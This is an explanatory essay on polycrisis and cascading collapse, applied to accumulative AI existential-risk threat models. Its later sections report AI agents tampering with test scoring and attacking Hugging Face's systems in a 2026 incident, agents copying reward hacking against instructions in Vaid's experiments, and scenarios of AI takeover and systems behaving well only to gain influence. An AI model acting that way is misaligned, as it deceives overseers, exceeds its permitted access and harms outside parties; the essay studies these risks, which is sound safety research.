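Critics have dismissed "polycrisis" as a buzzword, and some say the world has seen overlapping crises before. Lawrence and colleagues reply that a clear definition can make the idea useful for research, though they deliberately leave some ambiguity about how much harm qualifies. They list eight global systems, which form 28 pairs, and six ways a pair can interact. With 168 possible links to choose from, a researcher could draw a plausible diagram connecting the crises of almost any year.

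The idea makes two claims that evidence could contradict. The first is that crises together usually do more harm than the same crises would separately. Researchers can calculate this in a model, as they did for pairs of firms in Ecuador, but they cannot rerun history with one crisis removed. The second is that crises increasingly happen at the same time. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest listing the crises of the past century by a fixed definition and looking for trends. This would help, but a century is a short record. If two unconnected systems each have a crisis in one year out of ten, both will have one in the same year about once a century. If a connection made this happen twice a century, the data could not reliably show the difference.

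The World Economic Forum has published network diagrams of global risks since 2007, based on surveys of leaders and experts in business. Scientists surveyed about the same risks generally judged them more likely and more harmful than the Forum's respondents did. Lawrence and colleagues point out that the links in the Forum's diagrams show which risks tend to go together, but not which ones cause others. They instead draw arrows for causes and loops for feedbacks, and recommend checking these with *process tracing*, in which a researcher looks for evidence of each step in a particular crisis.

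Engineers often use fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it. Helbing argues that fault trees do not account enough for feedback loops. Simulations can include feedback, but their results depend on rules that researchers may have little data to support. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts where data are missing. None of these methods will find a connection that nobody involved knows about, such as the carmakers' reliance on the same pigment factory.

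### From disruption to permanent collapse

Arnscheidt and colleagues describe global collapse as a rapid change after which the world can no longer meet most people's material needs. Such a collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors died out or never recovered.

Past collapses were usually partial and temporary. Around 1200 BC, the Hittite empire and the palace kingdoms of Greece fell within a few decades, and long-distance trade in the eastern Mediterranean shrank. Historians disagree about how much to blame drought, earthquakes, invasion and the loss of trade. Egypt survived in a weaker form, and cities on the coast of what is now Lebanon later prospered. The Greeks lost the use of writing for about four hundred years.

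Researchers have fitted the three patterns of synchronous failure to this collapse. But studying only the collapses can mislead, as it can with warning signals, so researchers also need to know how many societies survived similar stresses.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that past recoveries are a poor guide because earlier crises left other regions able to send resources and knowledge. The Black Death is a partial counterexample. It killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years from 1347, and little help came from outside because the plague had struck neighbouring regions too. Europe's population took well over a century to recover, but most of its kingdoms, farms and towns carried on.

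However, medieval survivors could keep farming with local tools and animals, which many modern farmers could not do. This difference is the strongest support for Manheim's concern about lost skills and equipment. Recovery might also be harder because people have already used most of the easily reached coal and oil. But survivors would inherit refined metals, improved crops, and books explaining how to make things that once took centuries to invent. These advantages might not make up for the lost fuel, but slower industrial growth would not amount to permanent collapse.

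Extinction would require much more. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, probably more than were alive when the Bronze Age kingdoms fell. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that survivors might live in scattered groups too small to cooperate effectively, and that each group could die out even on habitable land. They admit that any reasoning about life after a collapse is speculative and that complete extinction is a high bar. For a cascade to cause extinction, something would have to keep killing people after trade, power grids and most cities had failed, including in places that had never depended on them.

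## How has this reasoning been applied to AI?

Arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe have mostly centred on one extremely capable system that escapes human control. Two philosophers have instead built *threat models* (step-by-step accounts of how a danger could lead to harm) in which many smaller AI-related failures weaken a society and make one another worse. Researchers have also begun to test how behaviour spreads among AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

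### Many small harms and one trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the *decisive* route, an AI system far more capable than people abruptly causes extinction or permanent ruin. The usual example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which seizes the world's factories and power grids to make more of them. On the *accumulative* route, many less serious harms wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

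Kasirzadeh traces such a collapse through four stages:

1. **Perturbation.** Something goes wrong locally, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. **Propagation.** The effects travel to other systems that rely on that model.
3. **Amplification.** Errors grow as further systems build on them, or return through feedback loops and grow again.
4. **Transition.** Beyond a critical threshold, a small further disturbance abruptly changes how the whole system works.

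She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

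The argument depends most on the fourth stage, which has the least support. Without a threshold, the harms might only add up to a worse world that people could still repair. Kasirzadeh says that estimating the critical threshold is beyond the scope of the paper, and that researchers still need to build and validate models of the feedbacks.

The scenario does little to fill this gap. According to the hypothesis, a modest disturbance could collapse a weakened society, but the scenario uses an enormous one, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents. Such an attack might cause a disaster even in a healthy society, so the scenario does not show how much the earlier erosion contributed. It also does not specify how failures spread, which leaves unclear whether extra connections would help or harm. Kasirzadeh cites Buldyrev and colleagues' work on interdependent networks for the idea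 that failures overload other components, but nodes in their model fail through dependence on other nodes, not through overload.

### Harms that make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a threshold. Bales assumes that in the coming decades, no single actor dominates the world; change is fast, but slow enough for people to respond with the help of AI tools; and AI agents become common without becoming insatiable or pursuing harmless-looking goals by radically unexpected means, as the paperclip machine does. Bales doesn't defend these assumptions, so the model describes what could happen if they hold at the start.

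The first claim, HARMS, is that AI will cause several kinds of harm. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lost wages and jobs, and the concentration of wealth and power.

The second claim, INTERACTION, is that these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Fialkowski and colleagues made the same comparison for pairs of firms in Ecuador. Bales's main reason is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 strained British hospitals. Wealthy people may be too well protected to notice the damage or act on it, and disinformation can prevent agreement about what is wrong.

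For example, suppose a government can handle 10 units of trouble a year. Cyberattacks that cause 6 units do no lasting harm on their own, and neither does unemployment that causes 6. Together they cause 12, so 2 units go unhandled. If unrest over unemployment also cuts the government's capacity to 7, then 5 go unhandled. But an early cyberattack might lead the government to expand its capacity to 12, so that it could handle both. Bales accepts that harms can offset one another in this way but sets those cases aside to focus on how things could go badly wrong.

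The third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales describes three ways this might happen:

- **Extreme concentration of power.** A few people or states use AI to gain control and then to keep it.
- **Systemic loss of control.** Competition pushes organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which pursue narrow interests or easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human wellbeing.
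- **Takeover.** AI systems seize power from a society that has already given them much of it and is too divided to resist.

CATASTROPHE is the most important claim and has the weakest support, and Bales acknowledges that this part is speculative. There is direct evidence for many of the individual harms, and some historical evidence that inequality and exhausted institutions make other problems worse. But a society can suffer badly from interacting crises and still recover. Bales also allows the opening assumptions to stop holding at this stage, so a world with many centres of power can become one ruled by a few. This is legitimate because the assumptions describe only the starting point, but it leaves the argument with the least evidence for the largest change it has to explain.

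### What events have overtaken

Bales finished the text in February 2025 and warned that it would become outdated. It describes the cyber abilities of language models as "rudimentary", which is no longer true. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking, and in the process successfully attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Bales also wrote that AI-written text was roughly as persuasive as human writing, which now understates AI's abilities.

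The incident also casts doubt on Bales's third assumption, because breaking into another company's computers is a radically unexpected way to pursue the harmless-looking goal of scoring well on a test. Kasirzadeh's scenario has networks of semi-independent AI programs attacking infrastructure by 2040, and a simpler form of coordinated attack has already occurred, 14 years before that date. These developments make the first steps of both models more credible, but they are not evidence that the resulting harms would push a society past a point of no return.

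### Does there have to be a decisive moment?

Kasirzadeh presents the accumulative route as an alternative to the view of the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". The two views conflict less than this suggests, because Ord is defining the catastrophe itself and Kasirzadeh is describing what leads up to it. A lake can take in nutrients for decades and then turn murky quickly. Similarly, in the MISTER scenario, the cyberattack or the wars that follow could be Ord's decisive event, even though the damage that made them fatal took years to build up.

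In part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a society that gradually comes to rely on automated systems so heavily that it could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then suddenly puts a few systems in conditions unlike any they were trained for. Their malfunctions make conditions stranger for other systems, which then malfunction too. Christiano adds that some systems may have learned to behave well only because it brought them influence, and might stop once the crisis removed that incentive.

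This argument is the closest of the AI arguments discussed here to the overload models, because it describes failures that each put more stress on the systems still working. Such a cascade could therefore have a real threshold. To find it, researchers would have to measure how much one system's failure changes the inputs of the next, and how much change the next system can tolerate before it fails too.

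The *gradual disempowerment* that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 may not need a tipping point. Governments and companies now have to give some weight to people's interests because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and people lose much of their power to object. Each replacement can look sensible, and anyone who refuses risks falling behind competitors who accept. In the landscape picture, the valley slowly moves somewhere people would not have chosen, with the ball still resting in it.

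Such a process could still contain a tipping point if losing influence made people less able to prevent further losses. But the argument works even if every step has a proportionate effect. It does require a reason why people could not reverse the change later, because people who hand over a task can take it back if they have kept the necessary skills and legal powers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

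Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. They included 20,111 agents from six models, counting each agent once per round.

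In one experiment, Vaid let agents read a record of their teammates' earlier work and varied how many accepted cheats it contained. The table shows the share of agents that then cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

This is strong evidence of contagion, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. The first example had by far the largest effect, so the cheating spread more like a disease than like failures in Watts's model, where a well-connected node withstands its first failed neighbour. Official approval helped the cheating spread but was not essential. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. The record may have suggested to agents that cheating was allowed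 and also shown them how to do it, since it included code that worked.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Warnings from the honest agents held it to 12%. Overall, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

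The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of contagion than the table, because most agents were not randomly assigned a cheating neighbour, and some cheated before any of their neighbours had. The networks also do not show a threshold. Showing one would require varying the number of planted cheaters, or how readily agents copy, and finding a level at which cheating suddenly takes over. A researcher could look for a second stable state by removing the planted cheater and checking whether the cheating continued.

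After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In these experiments, cheating depended heavily on what the agent could see at the time.

### Minorities that flip a convention

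*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied something closer to a true threshold. Pairs of language-model agents repeatedly chose a name for something without consulting each other. They gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't, and each agent's memory usually covered its last five turns. Groups of 24 soon agreed on a single name, although no agent was told it belonged to a group.

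The researchers then started groups that all used one name and added agents that always used another. If the added agents exceeded a critical share, all the others switched, and otherwise the group stayed mixed. The critical share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the names.

The lowest figures need careful interpretation. The 2% result came from a group of 48, so it represents one agent. In another model's groups, the agents abandoned the weaker name without outside pressure, which shows that the original convention was unstable. For most models, the researchers also counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

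In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated increasingly large populations and found that the critical share settled at a stable value, so the threshold is not just a product of chance in small groups. The threshold could also depend heavily on the direction of change, which is known as hysteresis. In one case, a committed 3% was enough to replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Together, the stable threshold and the hysteresis make a good case for real tipping points in these simulated populations.

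The threshold also depends on how well connected the committed agents are. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents in networks with large hubs, using recorded probabilities of each model's choices instead of running the models live. The median critical share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links.

However, the game has a built-in positive feedback because it rewards agents for agreeing, whereas Vaid's agents had no such reward. Switching between two meaningless names also breaks no rule and harms nobody. The results therefore don't show that a small minority could make a population of agents abandon a safety rule. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that language models behave inconsistently when researchers use them to simulate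 human societies. That matters for applying these thresholds to people, though Ashery and colleagues were studying the AI agents themselves.

### When everyone uses the same model

AI systems can make the same error at the same time even if they never communicate. Suppose 100 banks each use AI to decide whether to sell a certain kind of bond, and each system has a 1% chance each day of wrongly deciding to sell. If the errors are independent, an average of one bank sells by mistake each day, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the banks use the same model with the same data, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance each day that all 100 sell at once.

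The shared error is a common-cause failure, like the one that made Virginia's data centres disconnect from the grid at the same time. It can start a cascade when sales by 100 banks push the price down and other systems respond to the fall, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. Systems that use the same model can still behave differently, because users give it different information and its answers can vary. The danger is greatest when many users have set up their systems in similar ways and face the same event at the same time.

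Financial authorities have described this risk but have not measured it. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial authorities, listed reliance on a few suppliers and more closely correlated markets among the main dangers of AI in finance. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a weakness shared by widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. To estimate the danger, regulators would need to know which firms use which models for which decisions, and how similarly those models respond in a crisis.

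Vaid's experiments suggest that using a variety of models could help. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. If a cheat reaches an agent with six neighbours, and each of the other five has a 44% chance of copying it, each cheat leads to an average of 2.2 more and cheating spreads. If 55% of the agents never copy, the average falls to 0.99 and the cheating dies out. This is a rough illustration, since the 44% in the experiment included agents with several cheating neighbours. It also assumes that the second model has no weakness that spreads just as easily.

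Shared models can weaken safeguards too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information. Using one model both to do a job and to check it could create this problem, but it doesn't always, since the reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat was the same model as the agents that wrote the code.

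### Would anyone notice in time?

One objection to the accumulative model is that it is too complicated to help anyone predict or prevent a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, and that governments should monitor how harms combine across parts of society. But regulators would need to know what to measure, and without knowing the threshold, they can't tell at what level to act.

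Another objection is that a serious accident would alarm people into acting before the worst happened. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh doubts this for accumulative risks, which she compares to a financial crisis. Banks may hold less and less cash for years, but one that runs short can borrow from another. Each small problem is solved, so nothing prompts stricter rules, and the system seems sound until most banks run short at once. Vredenburgh therefore recommends looking directly for hidden weakness, as central banks do with *stress tests*, which calculate whether banks would survive a severe imagined shock.

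Vredenburgh also explains why caution may fail even when people know about the danger. A rule against taking a serious risk of disaster would probably not forbid any single new use of AI, because each adds so little risk. It might forbid the whole series of uses, but nobody decides on the whole series at once.

Some people answer that humans could always switch off a dangerous system. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this is often an effective safeguard, but note that stopping one system may not stop a process that involves many, or undo what people have already done with its output. Switching off a system that hospitals or banks rely on is also disruptive. Backup systems and staff who can still do the work by hand would make an off switch far more useful.

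### From local failure to permanent loss

The strongest objection to both threat models is to their last step, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but it is poor evidence that such harm would be permanent, because the world economy recovered within about a year. Grey and Segerie (2025) adopt Kasirzadeh's distinction in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and cite an earlier analysis according to which a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

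Sienicki and Sienicki turn this objection into a method. They divide the route to an existential outcome into a chain:

AI-related hazard → serious real-world effects → large-scale spread → failed intervention → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failed recovery → permanent loss

They insist that each of the six links needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. If each link has a 50% chance of holding once the previous one has, the whole chain has a chance of about 1.6%. If each link has a 90% chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 53%. Modest disagreements about individual links can therefore produce very different estimates of the overall risk. These figures cover only one chain, and other routes would add to the overall risk.

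Most of the evidence discussed here concerns the early links. Vaid's experiments show that a harmful behaviour can spread between agents, and the July 2026 incident shows that agents can cause damage outside the task they were given. Sienicki and Sienicki accept Buldyrev and colleagues' proof that failures can cascade through interdependent networks, but point out that it does not establish a path to extinction, or even show that a particular real network would fail that way.

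They also separate two kinds of existential risk:

total risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to permanent loss) + chance of permanent loss without such a catastrophe

For example, if an AI-related catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and a 1% chance of leading to permanent loss if it does, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 0.1%. A 2% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe would then make up most of the total risk. Research on cascades helps to estimate the first risk, but estimating the second requires evidence about whether people who hand over decisions to AI can still take them back in practice.
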